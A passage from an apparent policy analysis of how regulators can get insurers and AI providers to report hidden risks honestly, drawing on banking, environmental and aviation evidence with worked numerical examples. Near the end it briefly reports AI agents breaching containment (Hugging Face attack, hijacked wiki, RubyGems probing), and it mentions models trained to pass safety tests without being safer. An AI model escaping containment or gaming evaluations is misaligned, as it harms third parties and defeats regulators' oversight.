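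Their model also implies how often the authority should examine each kind of report. Suppose the settlement is €120 million for a serious hazard and €60 million for a moderate one, and a company caught lying pays €600 million in total. The authority should then examine 20% of the companies that report nothing, about 11% of those that admit a moderate hazard and none of those that admit a serious one. A company that reports a serious hazard as moderate would pay €60 million and face an 11% chance of paying another €540 million. On average it would pay about €120 million, the same as if it had told the truth. An authority with few evaluators should therefore have them spend most of their time on the companies that admit the least. Never examining those that admit a serious hazard would be rash, though, because a real provider that admits one may have another.

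The discount should depend on how much the authority already knows. If a company has a 20% chance of being caught, the settlement has to be as low as €120 million for the company to accept it. Once investigators have enough evidence to raise that chance to 80%, the company should be willing to pay up to €480 million. A provider that reports only after a whistleblower has gone to the authority should get a much smaller discount than one that reported a month earlier.

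Discounts for reporting have a limited effect on the provider with the pathogen problem, because its €400 million cost comes from a delay rather than a fine, and the authority cannot reduce it without letting the dangerous model out sooner. Even if the authority charges nothing for reporting, a €600 million fine deters concealment only if the chance of being caught is at least two-thirds. The authority therefore has to raise the chance of detection or the cost of concealment.

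Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some offenders stay silent. The discount may be too small, or the offender may underestimate the risk of being caught or not realise it has done anything wrong. It may also know that the authority is less likely to catch it than other offenders, so the companies best at hiding offences are the least likely to settle. For example, if the average chance of detection is 20% but one company correctly puts its own at 5%, it expects to pay only €30 million by staying silent and will turn down a €120 million settlement.

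### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell mostly consider people who know what they have done. A large company often has to find out what its employees have done, and the penalty can discourage it from trying. Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) analyses this problem under strict liability, where a company pays for its employees' offences however carefully it supervised them.

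Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which monitoring employees prevents offences but leaves the company worse off. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one half because investigators can obtain what the company found. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes monitoring even less attractive, because monitoring adds half a fine to what the company expects to pay.

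In one case, the US government used taped phone calls from the securities firm Princeton Newport as evidence of alleged wrongdoing by the firm.

The problem is smaller when monitoring prevents more offences. In a second example, monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the chance of detection from one fifth to one third. Suppose each offence causes €30 million of harm and the fine is €90 million, which is the harm divided by the one-third chance of detection. Monitoring then lowers the company's expected fines by €30 million, from €90 million to €60 million. It also prevents three offences, which would have caused €90 million of harm. If monitoring costs €50 million, society would benefit from it, but the company would still refuse to pay for it.

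One remedy is to fine a company only if it failed to monitor properly, so that a company that did monitor properly isn't fined for what it finds. But that company then doesn't pay for harm that occurs despite its monitoring, so it may do too much risky business, and courts have to know what proper monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixture, with a high penalty that is reduced substantially, but not to zero, for companies that monitored, investigated and reported. They argue that even a badly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none.

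Their examples concern employees who break the law, but the same reasoning applies to a provider deciding whether to test its model. Say the test costs €10 million and would reliably reveal the pathogen problem if there is one. The authority catches 15% of dangerous models after launch and imposes the full €3.6 billion cost whether or not the provider knew. If the provider thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous:

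- Without the test, it expects to lose 30% × 15% × €3.6 billion = €162 million.
- With the test, it expects to spend €10 million + 30% × €400 million = €130 million.

The provider runs the test. But if it puts the chance of danger at 5%, skipping the test costs €27 million and running it costs €30 million, so it launches without testing. The sanctions are the same in both cases, and they would be strong enough to make the provider report a problem it knew about, but they are too weak to make it search for one it considers unlikely.

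A separate penalty for skipping the test can close this gap. If the authority has a 50% chance of noticing the omission and fines the provider €20 million for it, the provider expects to lose another €10 million by not testing, so testing becomes cheaper. A modest fine is enough because it only has to make up a €3 million difference, and because an authority can notice a missing test much more easily than a hidden danger. If the law punishes only providers that *knew* about the danger, the fine for skipping the test has to be much larger, because a provider that doesn't know about the danger then escapes every other penalty.

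Arlen has continued to argue that firms that report must fare better than firms that do not. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen says that strict liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate". In a second Corporate Crime Reporter article, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, Arlen warns that criminal law tends to bring ruinous consequences beyond the sentence. A firm that expects ruin even after cooperating has little reason to start an investigation. Hamdani and Klement, two legal scholars writing after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, similarly argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct. These arguments are a reason for caution about the €3 billion withdrawal.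 The withdrawal makes a provider that has found a danger more likely to report it, but it could also make providers afraid to look for dangers if they doubt that reporting will spare them.

### When silence gives a firm away

The approaches discussed so far require the authority to catch a firm that misreports its risks. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that this may sometimes be unnecessary. If a firm can prove that its risks are low, the authority can treat its silence as a sign that they are high.

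Suppose five providers have tested their models, which gave dangerous help in 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of attempts. The authority knows these five rates but not which provider got which. It restricts each model according to the rate it expects from that model. A provider can keep its result secret but cannot fake it.

If all five stay silent, the authority assumes the average, 2%. The providers with 0% and 1% then publish their results to get lighter restrictions. That leaves 2%, 3% and 4%, with an average of 3%, so the provider with 2% publishes as well. The average of the last two is 3.5%, so the provider with 3% publishes. Only the 4% provider has nothing to gain by publishing, so the authority can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

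This argument depends on several conditions. The authority must be able to verify results, or all five providers will report 0%. Publishing a result must not reveal trade secrets, or a provider with a good result may also keep quiet, and the authority can then infer little from silence. The authority must also be able to act on suspicion, by restricting a model or demanding a better report without proof of danger. Otherwise, a silent provider loses nothing.

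The most important condition for self-assessment is that the authority knows the firm has tested for the risk. In a changed version of the example, half of all providers have no result because nobody has built a suitable test for their type of model. On average, their models give dangerous help in 2% of attempts. Providers with results of 3% or 4% can now withhold them and be mistaken for providers with no result. The authority estimates an average of about 2.4% for all providers that publish nothing, so those with results of 0%, 1% and 2% still publish, and those with 3% and 4% do not.

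A rule that forces providers to publish whatever they find would expose those two, but it would also weaken providers' incentive to test. When publication is voluntary, a provider that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so testing reduces the rate that the authority expects of it from 2.4% to 1.6% on average. When publication is compulsory, the average is 2% with or without a test, so a provider that can get away with not testing saves the cost of the test. A duty to disclose therefore works best together with a duty to test, or at least a duty to tell the authority about every test the provider starts.

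### Letting the firm name its own limit

Banking regulators faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They wanted banks to hold enough capital to cover losses from trading shares, bonds and currencies, but each bank knew its own risks much better than they did. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analysed a proposal to let each bank state the largest trading loss it expected over a fixed period. That figure would become the bank's capital requirement for trading, and the bank would face a penalty if it lost more. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) had invited public comment on the idea, with fines, extra capital or limits on trading as possible penalties.

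The bank has a reason to understate its risk, because capital is expensive, and a reason to overstate it, because exceeding the limit is expensive. Suppose it costs a bank 5 cents to tie up an extra euro of capital for a year, and the fine is a fixed multiple of any loss above the limit. The bank adds capital until:

cost of an extra euro of capital = fine per euro of excess loss × chance of exceeding the limit

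With a fine of €1 per euro of excess loss, the bank picks a limit that it expects to exceed one year in 20. To reduce that to one year in 100, the regulator has to charge €5 per euro. For one year in 200, the standard behind the SCR, the fine would be €10 per euro. In *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, Prescott (1997) likewise found that the proposed schedules could require high fines and were less efficient than the best schedule in the paper's model.

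Pre-commitment is attractive because it encourages a bank both to investigate its risks and to report them honestly. The bank pays for a loss above its limit whether it lied or never looked, so the regulator does not have to prove what the bank knew. Knowing its risks better also saves the bank money, because it can hold just the capital it needs. Pre-commitment also avoids the difficulty that Arlen identified, at least when trading losses show up in the accounts whether or not the bank investigated its risks.

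Kupiec and O'Brien tested the idea on 12 imaginary banks with different lending opportunities. Deposit insurance gives these banks a reason to gamble, because shareholders keep the gains while the insurance fund covers part of the losses if the bank fails. A fine of one dollar per dollar of excess loss cut the total value of this subsidy to shareholders from 69 to about 21 (in the model's units), and lowered the value of the banks' shares by less than 4%. A fine of two dollars cut the subsidy to about 11, but raising it to three dollars made almost no further difference.

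The banks that still had large subsidies were those that did best by gambling. If such a bank wins, it pays no fine, and if it loses badly enough to fail, the regulator cannot collect one. Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre-Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded that the approach works when banks cannot fail, which is when it is not needed. That seems too harsh, given how much risk the fine removed from the other banks in the simulation, but it is a serious objection to relying on pre-commitment for a weak bank. Kupiec and O'Brien suggested lower penalty rates for banks with more capital, and closer supervision for those with too little.

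A bank could also move its gambling from trading to lending, where the commitment does not apply. Similarly, an AI provider whose commitment covered only one kind of risk might take more risks of other kinds.

Such a commitment could work for an AI risk that an authority can measure by counting failures. A provider might state that its filters let through at most one in 10,000 dangerous requests, and agree to pay if the authority's own tests found more. The authority could check this with a few hundred thousand automated attempts, but it could not use the same method to check an estimate of the probability that the model contributes to a pandemic.

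### Rare disasters and firms that cannot pay

All these models become less reliable for the harms that matter most. Suppose nobody will learn of the pathogen problem unless someone uses the model to cause a disaster, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,000. To outweigh a €400 million delay, the penalty would have to be €400 billion. A provider worth €50 billion can lose no more than that, so staying silent costs it at most €50 million on average, and it launches without reporting the problem. A larger fine after the disaster can't fix this, so the authority has to find the problem beforehand, through its own tests or a whistleblower.

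The same limit applies to smaller harms if the firm is already in trouble. An insurer with €5 million left to lose treats a €50 million fine as a €5 million one. If honest reporting would put it out of business anyway, it has nothing to lose by hiding its risks and hoping for a good year. Arlen and Kraakman note that a duty to take specific steps can have an advantage over strict liability when a company might be insolvent. If the authority fines a provider €20 million for a missing test while the provider still has money, the fine can be a stronger deterrent than a €400 billion one that nobody could pay.

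Penalties may also have less effect on large firms if those firms expect regulators not to impose them. The Federal Reserve Board thought that regulators should be able to suspend penalties during a market-wide crisis, but asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive to report honestly. Similarly, an AI provider whose model runs in thousands of hospitals and offices might assume that no authority would dare to withdraw the model.

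### Risks that nobody can measure

A firm can compare the two sides of the inequality only if it can quantify both. The Federal Reserve Board admitted that nobody can estimate rare trading losses with much precision, and that checks against past results are poor at detecting a model that badly understates those losses.

Suppose two insurers each claim to have a 1-in-200 chance of a ruinous year. The first is right, but the second's true chance is 1 in 50. The first has about a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a ruinous one, and the second has about an 82% chance. A supervisor that punishes only bad outcomes would therefore usually punish neither, and if it did punish one, it might be the honest insurer, for bad luck.

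Some AI risks have no agreed test and no record of past losses. The authority can then judge only whether the provider searched for them sensibly, which is difficult when experts disagree about what counts as sensible. Arlen and Kraakman warn that uncertainty about the legal standard can lead firms to do too much or too little, even if courts get the standard right on average. If the standard is current industry practice, a provider may also have a reason not to invent a better test, because it would then have to run that test.

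### Employees with their own reasons

In the main models, the firm makes a single decision in its shareholders' interest, but in practice a product manager may decide whether the test result reaches the board. Suppose a firm that conceals the result has a 15% chance of being caught and losing €3.6 billion. Concealment then costs it €540 million on average, so it would rather report the result and accept a delay that costs €400 million. The manager, however, gets a €2 million bonus if the launch happens on time and would lose €1 million in salary and reputation if the concealment came out. With the same 15% chance of being caught, concealment costs the manager €150,000 on average, far less than the bonus, so the manager does better by concealing the result.

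A larger fine on the firm does not make employees more willing to report problems unless the firm passes the pressure on to them. It could pay their bonuses three years after launch and cancel them if a hidden problem emerges, or let testers report directly to the board. Arlen and Kraakman point out that such measures work only if employees expect the firm to carry them out. For example, a broker whose firm records phone calls may doubt that anyone listens to the recordings. The broker has more reason to expect that someone will if the law penalises the firm for not listening.

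Authorities can also penalise individuals directly. *Battle for our Souls* (2023) argues that both individuals and companies should be liable, and that company penalties should remove the expected profit from misconduct and encourage firms to detect and report it. It cites psychological evidence that people care about others and about social condemnation, and make most decisions by intuition. On that view, the manager may respond more to colleagues who openly disapprove of hiding test results than to a 15% chance of losing €1 million.

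However, personal penalties, like company fines, can discourage people from disclosing mistakes. A tester who ran the pathogen evaluation badly and could lose their job for it has a reason to keep quiet when they later notice the mistake. The authority and the firm would both do better to spare a tester who admits the mistake and penalise a manager who tells the tester to ignore it.

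## What does evidence from other regulated industries show?

The best evidence comes from banks, because many of them calculate their capital requirements from their own risk models, and researchers can later compare the estimates with what happened. Studies of trading and lending have found that banks report lower risks when this reduces the capital they must hold, especially if they have little capital to spare. A US programme that reduces fines for polluters who report themselves receives mostly reports of minor violations.

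### The Basel multiplier

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies forecasts every day how much it could lose. Under the global standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which countries put into their own law, the bank's losses should exceed its forecast on only one trading day in 100. Each day they do is called an "exception". Supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and raise the bank's capital requirement if there are too many.

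The requirement is roughly the risk figure from the bank's model times a multiplier. The multipliers in the table come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, and the probabilities come from the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many | Chance for a model with twice the proper rate of exceptions |
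|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | – | – |
| 5 | 1.70 | 10.8% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 1.76 | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| 7 | 1.83 | 1.4% | 23.6% |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | below 0.1% | 3.0% |

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year, but has about an 11% chance of producing five or more by bad luck. A model that produces exceptions at twice the proper rate has a 44% chance of staying below five. A threshold of five therefore flags some accurate models and misses many inaccurate ones, even with 250 results a year. The Committee treats five to nine exceptions as inconclusive and encourages supervisors to ask the bank for more information. At ten or more, the supervisor raises the multiplier to 2 or can stop the bank from using the model.

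The multiplier is a mild penalty. The Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard, so they mostly recover capital the bank should have held anyway. Suppose a bank should report a risk figure of €100 million and hold €150 million in capital, but it reports €80 million and holds €120 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight exceptions over the year. Its multiplier then rises to 1.88, which raises its requirement to about €150 million (€80 million × 1.88). The bank ends up with the right amount of capital after holding €30 million too little for a year.

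In theory, that gives the bank little reason to be honest. *It pays to violate* (Da Veiga, Chan and McAleer, 2012) compared risk models under the Basel rules and found that models with too many exceptions produced the lowest capital charges. The paper did not examine how banks behave, so it is evidence of what they could gain, but not of whether they try.

### Trading forecasts when capital is short

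Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks deliberately under-report their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations of forecasts and exceptions from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The multiplier ranged from 3 to 4 at the time, so it could increase by at most a third, as it can now.

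Exceptions are a good measure because they separate the size of a bank's risks from the accuracy of its reports. A bank that takes bigger risks should forecast bigger losses, but its losses should still exceed the forecast on only one day in 100.

With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank with an accurate model would average 0.63 exceptions. The banks' overall average was close to this, at 0.54, but it combined two very different periods. From 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09 a quarter, so they were probably overstating their risks. From 2007 to 2009, when the financial crisis made accurate figures most useful, they averaged 1.52.

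The crisis surprised almost everyone, so the researchers controlled for market-wide shocks and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the sample average. They estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%, the same as in the example above. The effect was larger at banks with big trading businesses, which could save more capital, and after a bank's share price fell, when new capital is harder to raise.

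Begley and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the banks that ran short of capital in 2008 may have had the worst models. They looked at the threshold of five exceptions, where extra capital and scrutiny begin. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters has a reason to be careful because it can expect to stay below the threshold, while a bank with four to eight will probably cross it anyway. Banks with four to eight averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for those with three or fewer.

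This test is limited because only 24 observations fell in the higher group, and because a bank with six recent exceptions could easily have a worse model than a bank with none. The link between a bank's own capital and its later exceptions is more convincing.

The working paper *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) looked at whether the multiplier makes banks improve their models. Sizova followed 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and recorded the model changes they reported. Of 252 changes, 146 lowered the bank's capital requirement. Where banks disclosed the amounts, these changes saved more than $125 million on average. The extra capital required by the multiplier averaged at least $11 million a quarter.

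Sizova estimates that each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to adopt a new model and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one, even though a bank with many recent exceptions ought to fix its model. New models were normally associated with fewer exceptions, but with more at banks already subject to a higher multiplier. More hours of supervisor training seemed to reduce this problem, and Sizova concludes that the quality of supervision probably matters more than the quantity.

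In 2013 the Federal Reserve introduced stricter rules on how US banks measure and report trading risk. Sizova found that US banks then had about 1.5 times as many exceptions as banks elsewhere and reported roughly 35% less risk. Some of the fall in reported risk may have been real, because US lawmakers were also restricting banks' trading, but a real fall would not explain the extra exceptions.

Sizova warns that the newest Basel rules halve the maximum increase in the multiplier, which could make banks less honest. That seems overstated, because the Committee also halved the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so a bank with ten exceptions must still hold a third more capital.

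Banks can lower their reported risk without writing anything false. They have to choose a simulation method, a holding period and how many years of past data to use, and each choice affects the result. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. A bank that bases its forecasts on three calm years can defend that choice to a supervisor, much as the insurer can defend planning for floods using only the last ten years of data.

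### Different estimates for the same borrower

Banks can also use their own models to set the capital they hold against loans. They estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. Checking these estimates takes longer than checking trading forecasts, because most borrowers do not default in any given year.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. They used large US loans shared by several banks, each of which reports its own estimate for the borrower to the authorities. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it.

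Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. The effect was stronger for private companies, which outsiders know less about. It remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as their appetite for risk.

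At banks with little capital, the reported estimates also explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans. When pricing loans, these banks seem to have used information that they left out of their estimates for the regulator.

The main weakness of this design is that it measures disagreement among banks, so if four cautious banks overestimate a risk and a fifth gets it right, the fifth looks biased. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

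*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. Germany introduced model-based capital requirements for loans in 2007, and the large banks moved to them one portfolio at a time. As a result, two banks could be estimating the same company's default risk in the same year when only one bank's estimate determined the capital required for its loan.

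The banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Borrowers defaulted on these loans more often than the banks had estimated, whereas the estimates that did not affect capital had no such bias. Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known the risk was higher than they reported.

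Supervisors had approved all of these models, often after waiting for more data, but the estimates were still biased. The bias was much larger for new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans issued in the year before it. The estimate for an existing borrower did not change significantly when its loan moved to the new system, so the banks had not simply marked down their old estimates.

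Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. For example, a loan officer may have learned which risky customers the model rated as safe. The bias was also worse where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves.

The banks started with the loans they knew best, according to an earlier draft of the study (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), so the order of the portfolios was not random. This should have made the estimates for those loans more accurate, so it probably does not explain the bias. Higher interest rates could also reflect weak competition, and the researchers accept that other explanations are possible. But this is the strongest of the bank studies because it compares the same company in the same year.

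National supervisors may also be reluctant to challenge their own banks. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found that during the European Banking Authority's 2011 capital exercise, banks substantially increased their regulatory capital by changing how they adjusted the figures, without a matching increase in equity or a reduction in risk. The extent of this varied a lot between countries, which suggests that some national authorities let it happen.

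### Leniency for those who report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to give companies a financial reason to disclose violations. Under its Audit Policy, it reduces or waives civil penalties if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it and corrects it within 60 days. Companies cannot use the policy for repeated violations or for those that cause serious harm.

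*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a 2008 working paper by Toffel and Short, examined what happened after facilities reported violations and committed to policing themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the improvement came from facilities with clean past records, and Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement at those with worse records, the ones a regulator would most like to change. In the 2011 version, they concluded that the lighter scrutiny of companies that came forward was generally justified.

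Companies choose whether to report their violations, so it is hard to tell whether the policy caused the improvement. A new manager who wants to clean up a factory might report an old violation and replace the leaking valves, but would have replaced the valves even without the policy.

In other work, the same two researchers found that the EPA has to put substantial resources into enforcement before companies report their own violations, as the theory of self-reporting would predict. The violations companies disclose are also relatively minor and often concern missing paperwork.

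In US aviation, the agency that receives safety reports is separate from the one that punishes violations. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller can report an unsafe event to NASA, which removes the names before sharing its findings. If the Federal Aviation Administration discovers a violation by other means, it will normally waive the fine or suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

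A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a good reason to report it to NASA that week. The effect on safety is harder to measure, because more reports can mean either that pilots make more mistakes or that they admit more of them. The scheme also protects individuals, who have little to lose by describing a past mistake once they no longer fear punishment. Immunity would do less for an AI provider, because admitting a problem could still delay its launch.

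### Direct evidence on insurers and AI developers

Insurers also take advantage of discretion over their capital. Behn and colleagues cite Becker and Opp, who found that giving insurers more discretion in calculating their capital requirements led to much lower capital levels. This finding is better evidence about the SCR than about the ORSA.

In its Swedish survey, Finansinspektionen described the flaws in insurers' ORSAs but did not test whether insurers with less capital wrote more optimistic ones. The few governance add-ons also don't show whether extra capital improves later ORSAs, because EIOPA did not publish before-and-after comparisons.

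Supervisors could run a better test by comparing many of the solvency ratios projected in the reports they already have with the actual ratios. An insurer might project a ratio of 140% in three years' time and end up at 115%. The comparison would show whether insurers with little spare capital were more often too optimistic. Supervisors would have to allow for market crashes and changes in strategy, as the bank researchers did.

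Testing the SCR itself would be harder. If each of Europe's roughly 2,320 insurers had a 0.5% chance of losing more than its SCR in a year, 11 or 12 would do so in an average year. But a single storm or market crash can hit hundreds of insurers at once, so supervisors would need decades of results to tell whether the estimates were wrong or the insurers were unlucky.

The incidents of summer 2026 provide a little evidence about AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the first incidents before it could fine them, but they may have expected the news to come out anyway. A few incidents at two companies are not enough to show how the threat of a fine changes what developers report.

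Outside researchers can also check developers' published safety reports for missing tests or unexplained methods. This is a reasonable way to find omissions but much less useful for detecting over-optimism. The public report may also leave out material that the provider includes in its confidential model report.

The AI Office could adapt the method of Plosser and Santos by asking several outside evaluators to test the same model for the same danger, then comparing their results with the provider's. If the provider reported a lower success rate on dangerous tasks than the evaluators did in nine cases out of ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The Office would still have to check whether the evaluators had used a looser definition of success.

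### What should carry over to insurance and AI

Researchers have found that firms understate their risks more when they are short of capital. They found this in both trading and lending, using different methods and data from several countries, and it is the finding most likely to hold for European insurers. An insurer with a solvency ratio of 110% has more to lose from an unfavourable ORSA than one at 260%, so supervisors should read its ORSA more sceptically.

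The size of the bias probably won't carry over to insurers. A bank's estimate directly affects its capital requirement, whereas an ORSA rarely affects the SCR, so an insurer should have less reason to bias its figures than a German bank had.

For an AI provider, the pressure comes from launch dates and competitors. The bank studies make it plausible that a provider in a hurry will test less thoroughly, but they do not measure this. A provider might also fear a public disaster more than a bank fears a few extra exceptions.

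Both European authorities should expect bias to come more often from the choice of methods than from false statements. The German case also suggests that approving a method once is not enough. If the AI Office accepts a particular test, providers may gradually train models that do well on it without becoming much safer, just as banks made new loans whose risk the model underestimated. The Office would have to change its tests regularly and keep some of them secret.

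Supervisors can also compare what a firm reports with how it behaves when its own money is at stake, as the researchers did with interest rates. If an insurer reports little flood risk in a valley but has doubled its premiums there, the supervisor should ask why. An AI provider might report a low risk of cyberattacks while refusing to give the model access to the company's own servers. There may be an innocent explanation, but the AI Office could ask a specific question.

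The Basel multiplier is a poor template for either regime. It relies on 250 results a year, and even then it often fails to detect a bad risk model. An insurer gets only one result a year to check a one-in-200-year estimate, and an AI provider may get none until someone misuses its AI model.

Experience with the EPA's Audit Policy supports leniency towards a provider with a clean record that admits a small lapse, such as sending an update to its model report late. It does not show that leniency would lead providers to report a dangerous model. The policy excludes serious harm, and a company can usually fix a missing form within 60 days.

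## How does each tool treat a firm that reports bad news?

A firm that reports a hidden risk often fares little better than one that conceals it, and sometimes fares worse. How authorities use most of their tools depends on how large the danger is or how well the firm assessed it. Neither Solvency II nor the AI Act sets a fixed reduction in penalties for firms that come forward.

Suppose two insurers have the flood risk from the earlier example. Each has own funds of €320 million and an SCR of €200 million, but the SCR should be €24 million higher. The frank insurer explains the gap in its ORSA. The silent one knows about it but copies the standard formula's figure. Suppose also that two AI providers each have a model that gives working help with a dangerous pathogen in 2% of attempts. The frank provider reports this and delays its launch, while the silent one omits it from its model report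 and launches.

| Tool | How likely | How fast | How large | Ends when the defect is cured? | Does the frank firm fare better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remediation order | Common, but few name the ORSA | Months | Cost of the repair | Yes | Slightly |
| Risk-profile add-on | Rare | Months | Usually at least 10% of the SCR | Only if the risk or the SCR calculation changes | No, it pays sooner |
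| Governance add-on | Very rare | Months | Up to the supervisor | Yes | Usually |
| Information request | Likely | Weeks | Staff and legal costs | Yes, with a complete answer | Slightly |
| Evaluation | None known so far | Probably months | Staff time and access to the model | Ends with the test | Unclear |
| Ordered mitigation | None known so far | After an evaluation | Cost of the safeguard | The safeguard stays | Hardly |
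| Market restriction | None known so far | Possibly days in an emergency | Lost sales | Probably, but with no set review | Yes, if it reports before launch |
| Fine | None so far under the AI Act | Usually over a year | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No | Probably |

### Two insurers with the same flood risk

A remediation order makes the silent insurer do the analysis that the frank one has already paid for. If the analysis costs €200,000 and the supervisor orders it three years late, the silent insurer spends the same €200,000 three years later. The prospect of an order therefore gives an insurer little reason to do the work before it has to.

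The risk-profile add-on is harder on the frank insurer, at least at first. Both insurers have the same gap, so both face the same €24 million add-on once the supervisor knows about it, but the frank insurer may face it this year. If holding extra capital costs 6% a year, the add-on costs €1.44 million a year. The silent insurer saves that money for as long as nobody notices the gap, and Article 37 contains no charge for those years.

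If the supervisor has a 10% chance of discovering the gap each year, discovery would have to cost the silent insurer €14.4 million on top of the add-on to cancel out the saving.

A governance add-on could impose part of that cost. If it made up 30% of the total requirement, it would add €96 million to the silent insurer's SCR, raising it from €224 million to €320 million. The insurer's solvency ratio would be 100%, compared with about 143% for the frank insurer. The flood add-on's effect on the risk margin would then push the silent insurer's ratio just below 100%, and the insurer would have to submit a recovery plan.

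But €96 million of extra capital costs only €5.76 million a year at the same 6%, so the add-on would have to last two and a half years to cost €14.4 million. EIOPA reported two add-ons that were set and removed within 2017, which suggests that an insurer can often repair its governance much faster than that. The breach and the bad publicity might hurt the insurer more than the cost of the capital, but the silent insurer also knows that governance add-ons are extremely rare.

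These figures support the claim that a risk-profile add-on depends on the risk and is not reduced for candor, and that only the governance add-on differs between the two insurers. A supervisor could object that it has more discretion than this suggests. It can give a frank insurer time to buy reinsurance before deciding on an add-on, which may then be unnecessary. A silent insurer with poor records could also get a larger add-on if the supervisor has to calculate it from other companies' data.

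Supervisors could also informally reward an insurer for reporting a problem early by letting it hold a voluntary margin instead of a formal add-on. But EIOPA wants supervisors to impose a formal add-on when the gap is real, so an insurer cannot count on this.

The claim is right about how Article 37 calculates a risk-profile add-on, but the governance add-on is not the only thing that separates the two insurers. A supervisor can also fine an insurer that deliberately files a false ORSA. A frank insurer can still get a governance add-on if its repairs will take too long.

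### Two providers with the same dangerous model

Two OpenAI incidents allow a rough comparison between reporting and not reporting. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about the RubyGems one. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

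Euractiv also lists the wiki incident as unreported. This appears to be wrong, because The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had a report. The incident happened in the spring, though, so the report may have come late.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but still received formal questions in October, and the Commission is reportedly preparing proceedings against it. OpenAI has faced no publicly known penalty specifically for not reporting the RubyGems incident. Another AI company could conclude that reporting an incident only attracts attention.

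That conclusion would be premature. The Hugging Face attack was more serious, and Hugging Face had detected it on its own, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. The October questions cover every containment breach, so they may include RubyGems. If the Commission treats the unreported incident more harshly, companies will have a clearer reason to report future incidents.

A frank provider may also be more likely to have its model evaluated. If it admits the 2% result but refuses to install a better filter, the Commission has to run its own evaluation before it can order the provider to install one. The Commission's 36 evaluators would then be confirming a danger the provider has already admitted instead of looking for dangers that other providers have hidden. The provider can avoid this by offering a binding commitment to install the filter. If the Commission accepts such commitments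 quickly, frank providers can resolve the matter sooner, and evaluators have more time for providers that report nothing.

An order to mitigate the risk puts little extra burden on the silent provider, because both providers need the same filter. The silent provider can also sell its model until the Commission orders it to add the filter, while the delay costs the frank provider €400 million in the earlier example. The silent provider may therefore do better than the frank one even if the Commission catches it, unless the Commission also fines it or makes it take the model off the market.

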